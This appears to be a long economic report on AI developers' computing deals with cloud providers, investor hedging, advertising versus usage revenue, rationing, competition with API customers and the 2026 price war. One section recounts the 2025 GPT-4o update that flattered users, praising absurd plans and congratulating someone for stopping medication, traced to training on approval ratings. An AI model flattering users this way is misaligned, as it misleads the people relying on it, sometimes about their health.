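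Even with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers, Anthropic ran short of computing capacity. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth but had seen "80x growth per year in revenue and usage" in the first quarter. That figure is the quarter's pace projected over a full year. Revenue that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year, and Anthropic's run-rate revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early April. Customers had meanwhile complained about tighter usage limits.

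Anthropic turned to SpaceX, the owner of its competitor xAI. SpaceX agreed to provide all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI would keep using a separate site, Colossus 2. SpaceX's later filings described the lease as covering both sites, according to Chowdhry's *Nearly $45 Billion Computing Deal With SpaceX To Power Claude AI*. Anthropic would pay a lower rate at first, then about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

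SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the lease gave it $15 billion a year from a well-known customer. Anthropic got working chips within weeks instead of waiting for a new data centre. But either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter, more than a third of what Anthropic spent on all computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Replacing that much capacity in three months would be very difficult. SpaceX might give up the rent if xAI needed the chips or another customer offered more.

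### Backers that fund competing developers

Cloud companies have also diversified their investments. Amazon and Microsoft have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic while developing their own models. The chipmaker Nvidia has invested in both developers as well.

| Backer | In OpenAI | In Anthropic | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About $13 billion | Up to $5 billion | MAI |
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion | $8 billion by 2024, and up to $25 billion promised in 2026 | Nova |
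| Google | No comparable investment; sells its models and rents it computing | At least $2.55 billion by early 2025, and up to $40 billion promised in 2026 | Gemini |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Up to $10 billion | Nemotron |

These sums include both money already paid and conditional promises, but not the shares some of the companies bought when Anthropic went public. They still show that a backer no longer has to guess which developer will win. If customers move from OpenAI to Anthropic, Amazon's stake in OpenAI may lose value while its stake in Anthropic gains, and Amazon can rent computing to both. Futurum's *Amazon Q2 2026* noted that both developers have made large, multi-year commitments to use Trainium chips.

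In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported pre-tax gains of $53.4 billion, mainly from its earlier investment in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Amazon revenue soars as AI investments pay off* (2026). Its net income for the quarter was $62.6 billion. Most of the gain came from a higher valuation, so Amazon could lose much of it if Anthropic did badly. That gives Amazon a strong reason to keep supplying Anthropic even while it promotes OpenAI's models.

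Hedging protects the backers better than it protects any one developer. When Microsoft had only OpenAI's models to sell, it needed OpenAI to succeed. Now that it can also sell Claude and its own models, it can offer OpenAI less generous terms. Both the provider and the developer have gained better alternatives to a deal with each other.

### How much independence more suppliers bring

OpenAI has more freedom than it had in 2023, when a proposed collaboration with one of Microsoft's competitors did not go ahead. Microsoft can no longer keep OpenAI's models off other clouds, and OpenAI can sign its next computing contract with whichever supplier offers the best terms. Anthropic uses several suppliers, which reduces the damage if one of them raises prices or has a long outage.

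An alternative supplier improves a developer's position only if it has capacity to sell, and in 2026 very little was available. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion that year and still expected to fall short of demand (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). Its customers had already reserved much of its 2027 capacity. In June, Microsoft was so short of capacity that it turned to Amazon for more to run GitHub, its code-hosting service (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*). Anthropic had at least four large suppliers and still had to pay high short-notice prices in the third quarter.

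In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interviewee named Rolfes said Anthropic had more room for error than a smaller lab because it used so many providers. But Rolfes distinguished capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is running. A developer with five contracts may still have several suppliers waiting for the same scarce electricity or equipment.

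Moving work between suppliers takes engineering effort. Anthropic, for example, must maintain versions of its software for Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI took on some of the same work when it committed to Amazon's Trainium chips. A large developer can afford the engineers, and their experience with different chips makes its later threats to switch more believable. But a long commitment to one company's chips can recreate some of the dependence that exclusivity caused.

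Many sales still pass through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep part of what customers pay. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. If a customer pays $100 through a marketplace that keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and a $20 cost. This helps explain Dresser's complaint in the April memo that Anthropic's accounting made its revenue look bigger than it was. Counting only the $80 would lower Anthropic's reported revenue but not its profit.

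A marketplace also puts competing models side by side. Mike Leone, an analyst quoted by Fried, thought that once every cloud had the leading models, the advantage would go to the provider that best handled a customer's data, governance and costs. If he is right, the end of exclusivity could help cloud companies and hurt developers, because customers would become more attached to their cloud than to any one model.

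Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders in early 2026, or about $280 billion, according to Foley. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue even higher, based on an analysis of the company's filings. Microsoft can hardly cut off a customer of that size without harming itself. OpenAI has already promised so much of its spending to Azure that it can choose other suppliers mainly for future purchases.

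## How demand shaped the products developers chose to build

Developers have to choose which users to serve with the computing they have secured. OpenAI built a free service for a mass audience and later began selling advertising to help pay for it. Anthropic concentrated on businesses, especially those that write software. Both companies have rationed access to their products when computing ran short, and both now compete with some of their API customers.

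### What each source of income encourages

| Source of income | Grows when | Encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscriptions | More people join and stay | Pleasing subscribers while limiting heavy use |
| Advertising | People see or click more adverts | A large free audience and frequent visits |
| Usage fees | Customers send more work | Models that can carry out long, valuable tasks |
| The developer's own applications | Users choose them over outside products | Direct contact with users, and rivalry with API customers |

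Developers profit most from light users when they charge a flat subscription, and from heavy users when they charge by usage, provided the price covers the cost of running the model. Usage fees could also reward a developer whose models use more tokens than a job needs, but customers compare bills, which discourages this. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

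Usage income is less secure than it looks, because customers can spend less without cancelling. Rolfes, interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual" and expected its subscriptions to disappear as people gave the models more work.

### Users and revenue in 2026

| Company | Users and customers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
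| OpenAI | More than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users (August 2026); 50 million paying subscribers (February 2026) | About $50 billion a year (November 2026) |
| Anthropic | More than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months (September 2026) | $17.0 billion in the third quarter; an estimated $80 billion a year (October 2026) |
| Google | 750 million monthly users of the Gemini app (late 2025) | Not published for Gemini alone |

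*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) is the source of the Gemini and subscriber numbers. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February, so fewer than 6% of them were paying subscribers. Anthropic does not publish a user count. Google can profit from Gemini without charging for it, because advertising brought in nearly three-quarters of Alphabet's $400 billion revenue in 2025, much of it from the search pages that Gemini helps defend.

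OpenAI's revenue is uncertain. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it was nearing $70 billion a year and that business sales had more than doubled since July. Nine days later, Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* corrected the total to $50 billion, so the claim about business sales also needs some caution. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the total had barely moved by the end of November and that growth had fallen short of the company's projections.

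The $80 billion figure for Anthropic is Sacra's estimate. Reuters Breakingviews, quoted by Willison (2026), explained that Anthropic calculates run-rate revenue by multiplying the last 28 days of usage sales by 13 and monthly subscriptions by 12, so one busy month raises the annual figure. Anthropic also includes the cut that cloud companies keep, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through a partner, which Futurum put at about 20 cents in the dollar. This difference doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. Cloud companies handle nearly half of Anthropic's sales, and if they kept a fifth of that revenue, Anthropic would still have about $72 billion.

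### Why OpenAI added advertising

More than nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing, but every answer uses computing power. According to Storyboard18, Sam Altman had once called advertising a "last resort". On 16 January 2026, however, OpenAI said it would test adverts in the United States. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) linked the decision to a wider search for revenue before a possible share offering.

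The adverts began appearing in February in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, an $8-a-month plan. OpenAI said that the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would have none (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, the company promised always to offer a plan without adverts but did not rule out adding them to other paid plans. It also promised that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

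OpenAI opened a self-service system for buying adverts in May, and small and medium-sized businesses soon made up "a material share" of sales, Axios (2026) reported. By the end of August, the advertising business had tens of thousands of advertisers and a run rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In December, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the run rate at $3 billion after a surge on Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) questioned whether that pace would last.

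Even $2 billion a year in advertising revenue is only about 4% of OpenAI's total, or roughly $2 per weekly user, compared with the $96 a year that a Go subscriber pays. Advertising has so far covered little of the cost of free users, but revenue from it has grown quickly, and few companies have an audience large enough to try it. It also takes OpenAI into Google's main business. People often ask ChatGPT what to buy, and advertisers pay well to reach them then.

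The new advertising income gives OpenAI a reason to want more conversations, particularly about purchases. In March 2026 OpenAI said its advertising test had caused "no impact on consumer trust metrics". This was the company's own assessment of a small trial that had run for less than two months, which was too early to show how a much larger advertising business might change the product.

### Why Anthropic could do without it

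Usage fees made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and subscriptions made up the rest. GeekPark, a Chinese technology publication, pointed out in its analysis of the prospectus that individuals contributed less than a fifth of revenue, because the subscriptions include business plans.

Programming accounts for much of the difference in how much customers spend. In the third quarter, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who did use it spent nearly $1,500 a month. A company short of computing power can earn far more from one such programmer than from hundreds of free users who see adverts.

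Anthropic still offers a free version of Claude and records the cost of running it as a sales and marketing expense. Much of its growth has come from programmers who tried Claude and then persuaded their employers to buy it. Anthropic warned investors that a competitor with a stronger consumer product could win over such users first, so it risks losing business customers if it neglects consumers.

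On 4 February 2026 Anthropic pledged to keep Claude free of advertising. It argued that people bring personal and difficult subjects to an assistant and should not have to wonder whether an advertiser has influenced the reply. It promoted the pledge in Super Bowl commercials that mocked adverts in chatbots. Altman called the commercials dishonest and said OpenAI needed to serve people who could not pay.

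The pledge gave Anthropic a selling point and cost it little revenue, because it had no comparable free audience to show adverts to. It is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if usage fees fell. Anthropic also left open the possibility of changing the decision, saying it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit it.

### When demand exceeds computing

Developers cannot add chips quickly, so a surge in demand forces them to ration computing power. They can cap usage, slow responses, delay features or borrow chips from research. When chips are scarce, serving free users also means giving up more revenue, because the same chips could have done paid work.

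OpenAI ran short of computing capacity in March 2025, when a new image generator was so popular that Altman said the company's chips were "melting". OpenAI limited requests and delayed the feature for free users. That August, after the launch of GPT-5, Altman published an order of priority for capacity. Paying ChatGPT users came first, followed by API customers up to the capacity already set aside for them. Better service for free users came third, which put OpenAI's mass audience ahead of some new API sales to businesses.

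Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in the same month, and in March 2026 it tightened limits during peak hours. OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits, Axios reported. Tech Brew (2026) wrote that frequent outages were pushing some of Anthropic's business clients to competitors. Anthropic said in its prospectus that changes to limits could damage its reputation and had led to accusations that it misled customers about what they were buying.

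A usage limit works much like a price. In November 2026, OpenAI found that it had been deducting too little from subscribers' allowances when they used GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its new models. After the correction, subscribers reached their limits 40% faster, so the same payment bought about 29% less use.

Training uses the same chips as serving customers. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to a source quoted by Axios, which frees some chips when most customers are working. But it cannot postpone research for long, because more than 80% of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). That figure overstates the revenue that would be lost to a delay, since some customers would presumably have kept using an older model if no new one had appeared. It still helps explain why Anthropic devoted more computing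 to research than to serving customers in the first half of 2026, even as those customers were running into limits.

### OpenAI's "code red" and the projects it dropped

OpenAI issued a "code red" on 2 December 2025, according to PPC Land, three years after Google issued one in response to ChatGPT. Google had released a strong new model, Gemini 3, two weeks earlier. Its Gemini app had also grown from 450 million to 750 million monthly users during the year.

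Altman told staff to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. To free people for that work, OpenAI postponed advertising, agents for shopping and health, and a daily briefing called Pulse. Postponing advertising delayed a source of revenue to protect the audience that revenue would depend on. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December and announced its advertising test five weeks later.

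OpenAI made deeper cuts in 2026. In March it announced that it would close Sora, a video-making app it had launched six months earlier, although Disney had agreed in December to license characters for the app and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Generating video takes a lot of computing power, and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI wanted to focus on coding and business products. Fidji Simo, the head of applications, had warned staff in March against "side quests".

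OpenAI also retreated from taking a fee on purchases inside ChatGPT. It launched Instant Checkout in 2025 but now recommends that most developers send buyers to an outside checkout (Hydari and Muzaffar, *Going Headless?*, 2026).

The Sora decision came almost four months after the code red and was not part of that order. By then, Anthropic's success with programmers threatened OpenAI as much as Google's chatbot did. OpenAI was moving towards Anthropic's kind of customer while it built up advertising, and the two companies' strategies were becoming more alike.

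### Entering their customers' markets

Coding tools were among the first large businesses built on other companies' models. Cursor and GitHub Copilot, for example, sent programmers' requests to Claude and paid Anthropic for the tokens. In August 2025 VentureBeat reported that those two products brought in more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, which left the company vulnerable if either switched to another model.

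Anthropic released Claude Code to all customers in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google launched their own coding agents that year. By February 2026, Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year, according to Besanson. A developer that sells its own coding tool keeps the margin that a separate tool-maker would take, and no intermediary can replace its model with a cheaper one. It can also see where the model fails on real work. Code suits training especially well because a computer can run it and check the result.

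Hydari and Muzaffar examine the same threat to specialist software in fields such as law and accounting. A company that owns a general-purpose agent can copy a specialist's features or have the agent choose other tools by default. It can also learn from what users accept and correct. Business contracts usually prohibit training on customers' data, but the agent's owner can still observe which tools people use and where work goes wrong. Open standards for connecting tools to agents do not remove this power, because the owner still decides which tool the agent uses.

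In this account, specialists are safest where someone must answer for the result, as when an accountant signs an audit and keeps the supporting evidence. They are more exposed where results are easy to check, as they often are with code. Investors have worried about both kinds of business. Thomson Reuters lost about 16% of its market value in one day in February 2026 after Anthropic released tools for legal work, although its CoCounsel legal assistant also works with Anthropic's models.

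### How a supplier might favour its own application

Besanson formally modeled a company that sells access to its AI model and also runs its own application. Such a company can harm competing applications without raising the price of access, by answering their requests more slowly, limiting the length of documents they can submit or withholding features.

In this model, the quality of application *i* as consumers see it is:

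*Q*ᵢ = *αq*ᵢ + (1 − *α*)*e*ᵢ

Here *q*ᵢ is the quality of the AI service the application receives, from 0 to 1, and *e*ᵢ is the effort its maker puts in. The weight *α* is the share of quality that depends on the AI service. The supplier first sets the access price, *p*, and the service quality for each application. Competitors then decide whether to enter, firms choose their effort and prices, and consumers pick an application. The gap between the service the supplier gives itself and the service it gives each competitor comes out as:

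Gap = (1 ÷ *γ*) × {*αms*ᵤ[(1 − *s*ᵤ) + *s*] − *pρη* ÷ *q*}

The first term in the curly brackets is the gain from attracting users, which depends on the profit margin of the supplier's own application, *m*, its market share, *s*ᵤ, and each competitor's share, *s*. The second term is the access revenue lost when poor service drives competitors away. It depends on the chance that a competitor is active, *ρ*, how strongly that chance responds to service quality, *η*, and the quality competitors receive, *q*. The cost parameter *γ* scales the result. The supplier profits from favouring its own application when the first term is larger, so its incentive to do so grows with *m* and shrinks as *p* or *η* rises.

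Suppose an AI supplier makes $10 from each user of its own coding tool and $4 from each of the 1,000 users of a competing tool it supplies. If it slows its service to the competitor and 100 of those users switch to its own tool, it gains $600. But if the competitor responds by moving its other 900 users to a different supplier, the first supplier loses $3,600. Slowing the service therefore raises expected profit only if the chance of that response is below one in six.

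Besanson's main model has a single supplier, whereas at least three large developers sell access to businesses. Besanson defends this simplification by arguing that a product built around one model's features may depend on that model even when alternatives exist, but also acknowledges that software for routing requests between models makes leaving easier and weakens the supplier's incentive to discriminate. Kahn reported that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, which makes this a serious objection. It matters less when an application's own users insist on a particular model, because changing supplier would drive them away.

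The paper's numerical results are unreliable. It estimates a service gap of 0.27 for Google, but with the values it lists for the company, the formula cannot produce a gap above 0.05, whatever the market shares are. The general argument about incentives does not depend on those numbers.

As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than competing tools, and proposed testing this by comparing speed, features and document limits. The evidence about access and price is clearer. In June 2025, Anthropic abruptly cut most direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also cited a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic restored access after another company bought Windsurf.

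In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate allowance in outside agents such as OpenClaw. Subscribers had to pay by the token to use those agents, while Claude Code remained part of the subscription. Anthropic said outside tools put an unusual strain on its capacity. That may well be true, but the change also made Claude Code cheaper than outside agents for heavy users.

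### Can the pursuit of approval change a model's behavior?

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which it praised absurd business plans and congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI traced the problem to the scores it used in training. A model learns to produce answers that earn higher scores. The update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI said the new score weakened the influence of another that had kept flattery in check.

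Some expert testers told OpenAI that the new version of the model seemed slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It sided with the users and later called that the wrong decision.

The case is good evidence that training on users' approval can make a model less honest, and that favourable trial results can outweigh staff doubts. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI was chasing revenue or longer conversations, because a thumbs-up measures neither and the company did not test adverts until the following year. However, The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people in the trial had been more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, which makes a commercial motive more plausible.

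Assistants from companies without a mass audience also flatter their users. In 2023 a study led by Anthropic researchers found flattery in five assistants, including Claude, and traced it partly to the human ratings that developers commonly use in training. A company with a mass consumer product can collect many more ratings and has a stronger reason to act on them.

Customers can also push a developer towards more honest models, as when public ridicule made OpenAI withdraw the GPT-4o update. But customers' preferences differ. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that it restored the old model for paying subscribers within days.

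## Price competition and how easily customers switch

Customers who dislike a model's behavior or price can try a competitor's. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly cut prices to win and keep customers. The effect on the two companies' income depends on how much more customers buy at lower prices and how readily they switch suppliers.

### Three measures of price

- The price per token is the figure on a developer's price list.
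- The price per task is what a customer pays for a finished piece of work, such as a corrected program. It depends on the token price and on how many tokens the model uses.
- The price per unit of capability is the cost of buying a given level of performance on standard tests.

Token prices can drop while customers' bills rise. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023, yet an index from the firm Silicon Data showed that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

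Agents can raise a customer's bill even as token prices fall, because they send earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. In October 2026 the average agent request on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one API, carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request that seemed to come from a person, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Agents also averaged 112 turns per conversation, compared with 6 for people. If the token price fell from $1 per million to 20 cents, an agent's request at the new price would cost 1.7 cents, about five times the third of a cent that a person's request cost at the old price.

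Customers also move to better models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price customers paid for input tokens stayed near $1 per million throughout 2025 because they kept choosing newer, more capable models.

### Prices and market leaders in 2025

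Demirer and colleagues collected prices and usage from OpenRouter's public pages. They also had Microsoft's records of what businesses bought through Azure between July 2023 and June 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft. To compare models of similar ability, they used Artificial Analysis's index, which combines eight tests.

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 87% cheaper than proprietary models with the same test scores and similar features. Proprietary models still handled most of the tokens on OpenRouter. The tests may miss differences in quality that customers notice, or customers may pay extra for a familiar brand, better support or more confidence about privacy.

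Hosts of open-weight models changed their prices more often than developers of proprietary models did. Weighted by use, open-weight prices changed in 10.5% of weekly observations and proprietary prices in 0.9%. Developers of proprietary models usually kept an old model's price unchanged and launched a better model at about the same price, which lowers the price per unit of capability but not the price per token. The difference persisted in 2026. Overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) counted 732 changes on OpenRouter between 22 August and 19 November, 97% of them for open-weight models.

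Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's usage at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models of December 2025 handled about 60% of tokens, and none of them had existed in February. The leading models also differed by type of work, with programmers using some of the most capable ones and people translating text mostly choosing cheaper, weaker ones.

Customers can switch models quickly without leaving a developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other companies' models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, seemed instead to attract new usage. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other events in the same weeks could have affected the results.

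OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the market. Many are start-ups and app developers, and programming made up nearly half of recent usage in the 2025 study. The platform's data exclude ChatGPT conversations and purchases made directly from a developer or a large cloud company. OpenRouter also makes prices easy to compare, so it probably attracts price-conscious customers. Large companies behaved differently in early 2026. YipitData's *AI & Software* found no meaningful change in the prices that big cloud customers paid, and those customers were sending a growing share of their work to high-end models.

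### How hard is it to change supplier?

A programmer can often try another model by changing one setting in a coding tool. Moving a company's regular work to another model is harder, because staff may have to rewrite instructions, test the results again and get approval for a new supplier. This extra work can keep a customer with its current developer even when a competitor is cheaper.

On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent more than 90% of their work to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that the firms were experimenting.

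The Azure records are an imperfect measure of loyalty to a developer. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so a firm that used two models may have bought both from OpenAI. A firm that used Azure for GPT-4 and Amazon's cloud for Claude would appear in these records to have only one supplier.

Multi-homing, the use of several competing suppliers at once, looked more common in *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), which tracked OpenRouter usage from January to April 2025 and examined four popular applications. Users of the coding tools Cline and Roo Code sent most of their work to Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek and others. The other two, both chat applications, each had a different mix of models.

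The two findings are compatible because an application such as Cline has many users, who can each choose a model. Even if each user stuck to one model, the application as a whole would still use several.

Fradkin was puzzled that demand for Claude persisted when switching seemed easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a programming test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Programmers may have valued something the test did not measure, trusted the brand, or used tools that worked especially well with Claude. The reason affects how long a developer can charge more. A competitor can match better quality with its next model, but customers whose tools and habits fit one supplier may stay even then.

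### How much more do customers buy when prices fall?

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought for a one per cent change in price. If elasticity is above one, a price cut raises total spending. People in the industry often call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

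Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of 1.11 by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. These hosts charge different prices on the same day, so differences in model quality do not distort the comparison. The estimate is imprecise, with an error range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Some of the measured response to price is automatic, because OpenRouter's software chooses a host for some customers partly based on price.

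An elasticity of 1.11 between hosts implies a lower one for the whole market, because customers who switch hosts when one cuts its price add nothing to total use. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that lower prices increase total spending in the short run. They think the effect could be larger over several years, since businesses take time to find uses for AI. A 2026 journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis does not list the elasticity among its main findings.

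With an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price multiplies usage by 2^1.1, or about 2.14, so revenue rises by only 7% (0.5 × 2.14 = 1.07). The table applies this to a developer that sells 100 units of use at $1 each. Serving costs start at 15 cents a unit, which was Anthropic's average cost per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026.

| Price and serving cost per unit | Units sold | Revenue | Serving cost | Left for research and other costs |
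|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and 15 cents | 100 | $100 | $15 | $85 |
| 50 cents and 15 cents | 214 | $107 | $32 | $75 |
| 50 cents and 10 cents | 214 | $107 | $21 | $86 |
| $1 and 10 cents | 100 | $100 | $10 | $90 |

If serving costs fall by a third, the developer can halve its price and be about as well off as before, but it would do better to leave the price at $1 and keep the savings. Halving the price becomes the better choice only when serving costs fall below about 6 cents, a drop of nearly 60%.

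This calculation leaves out competitors. A developer that keeps its price while others cut theirs may sell fewer than 100 units. A developer that cuts first may sell far more than 214, because it takes customers from the others as well as selling more to its own.

### The price war of 2026

OpenAI began selling GPT-5.6 Sol in early July 2026 for $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. On 14 July, Sam Altman said on social media that Sol was half the price of Fable 5 and that OpenAI would be "happy to deliver at one-quarter of the price" (Chang, 2026, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*).

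OpenAI made the first large cut on 30 July, lowering the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest model in that series, by 80% and the price of the mid-sized Terra by 20%. Anthropic responded on 10 August by making the low introductory price of Claude Sonnet 5 permanent. The prices in the table are in dollars per million tokens and come from Woolf's (2026) compilation in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

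| Date | Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Earlier prices, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 1, 0.10 and 6 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, for three months | 4 | 0.40 | 20 | 5, 0.50 and 30 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 0.25 | 50 | Fable 5: 10, 1 and 50 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 0.20 | 10 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 4, 0.40 and 20 |
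| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 0.20, 0.02 and 1.20 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0.20 | 20 | Opus 5: 5, 0.50 and 25 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 0.10 | 10 | GPT-6 Sol: 2, 0.20 and 10 |

OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within hours of each other on 22 September. OpenAI's model, GPT-6 Sol, disappointed users, and the company replaced it a week later with GPT-6.1 Sol. Woolf found the replacement about as good as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched on 3 September at $10 for input and $50 for output. GPT-6.1 Sol was a fifth of that price and came out within a month of Astra.

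The "cached input" column matters most to people who use agents. A model has to process all the text it receives before it can answer, but the developer can cache the results and reuse them if the next request begins with the same text. This takes much less computing, so the developer charges less for it. An agent repeats most of its earlier text at every step, so much of its input can come from the cache.

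A coding agent that reads 10 million cached tokens, sends 200,000 new ones and writes 50,000 would cost $14.50 to run with Fable 5, made up of $10 for cached input, $2 for new input and $2.50 for output. With Fable 5.1, the cached input would cost $2.50 and the total would fall to $7. Anthropic made this reduction without changing its prices for new input and output, the two that customers usually compare.

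Woolf estimated a larger saving of 70 to 75%, assuming that cached input makes up 96 to 99% of what agents' users spend. In the example, cached input makes up nearly 98% of the tokens but only 69% of the original bill, because new input and the agent's output cost much more per token. The actual saving depends on how much an agent writes and how often it can use the cache.

### Why developers cut prices

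OpenAI and Anthropic both said that their models had become cheaper to run. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI described using GPT-5.6 Sol itself to spread work more evenly across machines and to speed up the calculations behind each answer. Sol looked for steps that computers could do in advance, skip or carry out at the same time. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needed less computing than Opus 5.

Lower serving costs made the price cuts easier to afford, but they do not explain why developers passed the savings on to customers. If the elasticity of demand was near one, developers without competitors would usually have earned more by leaving prices unchanged. The timing of the Luna cut also points to competition. Developers often wait months before reducing a price, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted, but OpenAI waited three weeks. Unless serving costs fell about fivefold in that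 time, OpenAI either accepted a smaller margin or had set the original price well above cost.

Chinese open-weight models were probably the biggest influence on OpenAI's decision to cut Luna's price. DeepSeek had released V4 Flash in April at 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens, while Luna started at $1 and $6. OpenAI's announcement of the cut included a chart of quality against cost per task, and Woolf observed that Luna at its old price would have lost to another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro.

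Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic better explains the price cuts on larger models. Altman compared Sol directly with Fable 5, and both companies announced cheaper models on the same day. A week later, OpenAI reduced its cached-input price to 5% of its normal input price, the same ratio Anthropic had chosen for Opus 5.5. Customers were also watching their budgets more closely, so lower prices were effective at attracting them.

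Lower serving costs may have been a stronger motive for Anthropic's price cuts than the timing of its announcements suggests. The company spent $5.0 billion on computing at short notice in the third quarter, and a company that cannot meet demand normally has reason to raise prices. But if Opus 5.5 does the same work with less computing, moving customers to it frees chips to serve others.

Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-payments company Ramp, said the price war was reducing both developers' ability to profit from their models. Kharazian said that optimistic investors expect better models to sell for higher prices, but that technology normally gets cheaper as it spreads (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*).

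### What customers did after the discounts

OpenRouter offered GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra at half price from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenAI's own price cuts on 30 July raised the total discount to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. Sol stayed at full price, which makes it a useful comparison. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compared daily use during the offer with the nineteen days before it.

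| Model | Discount | Change in tokens | Implied change in spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | — |

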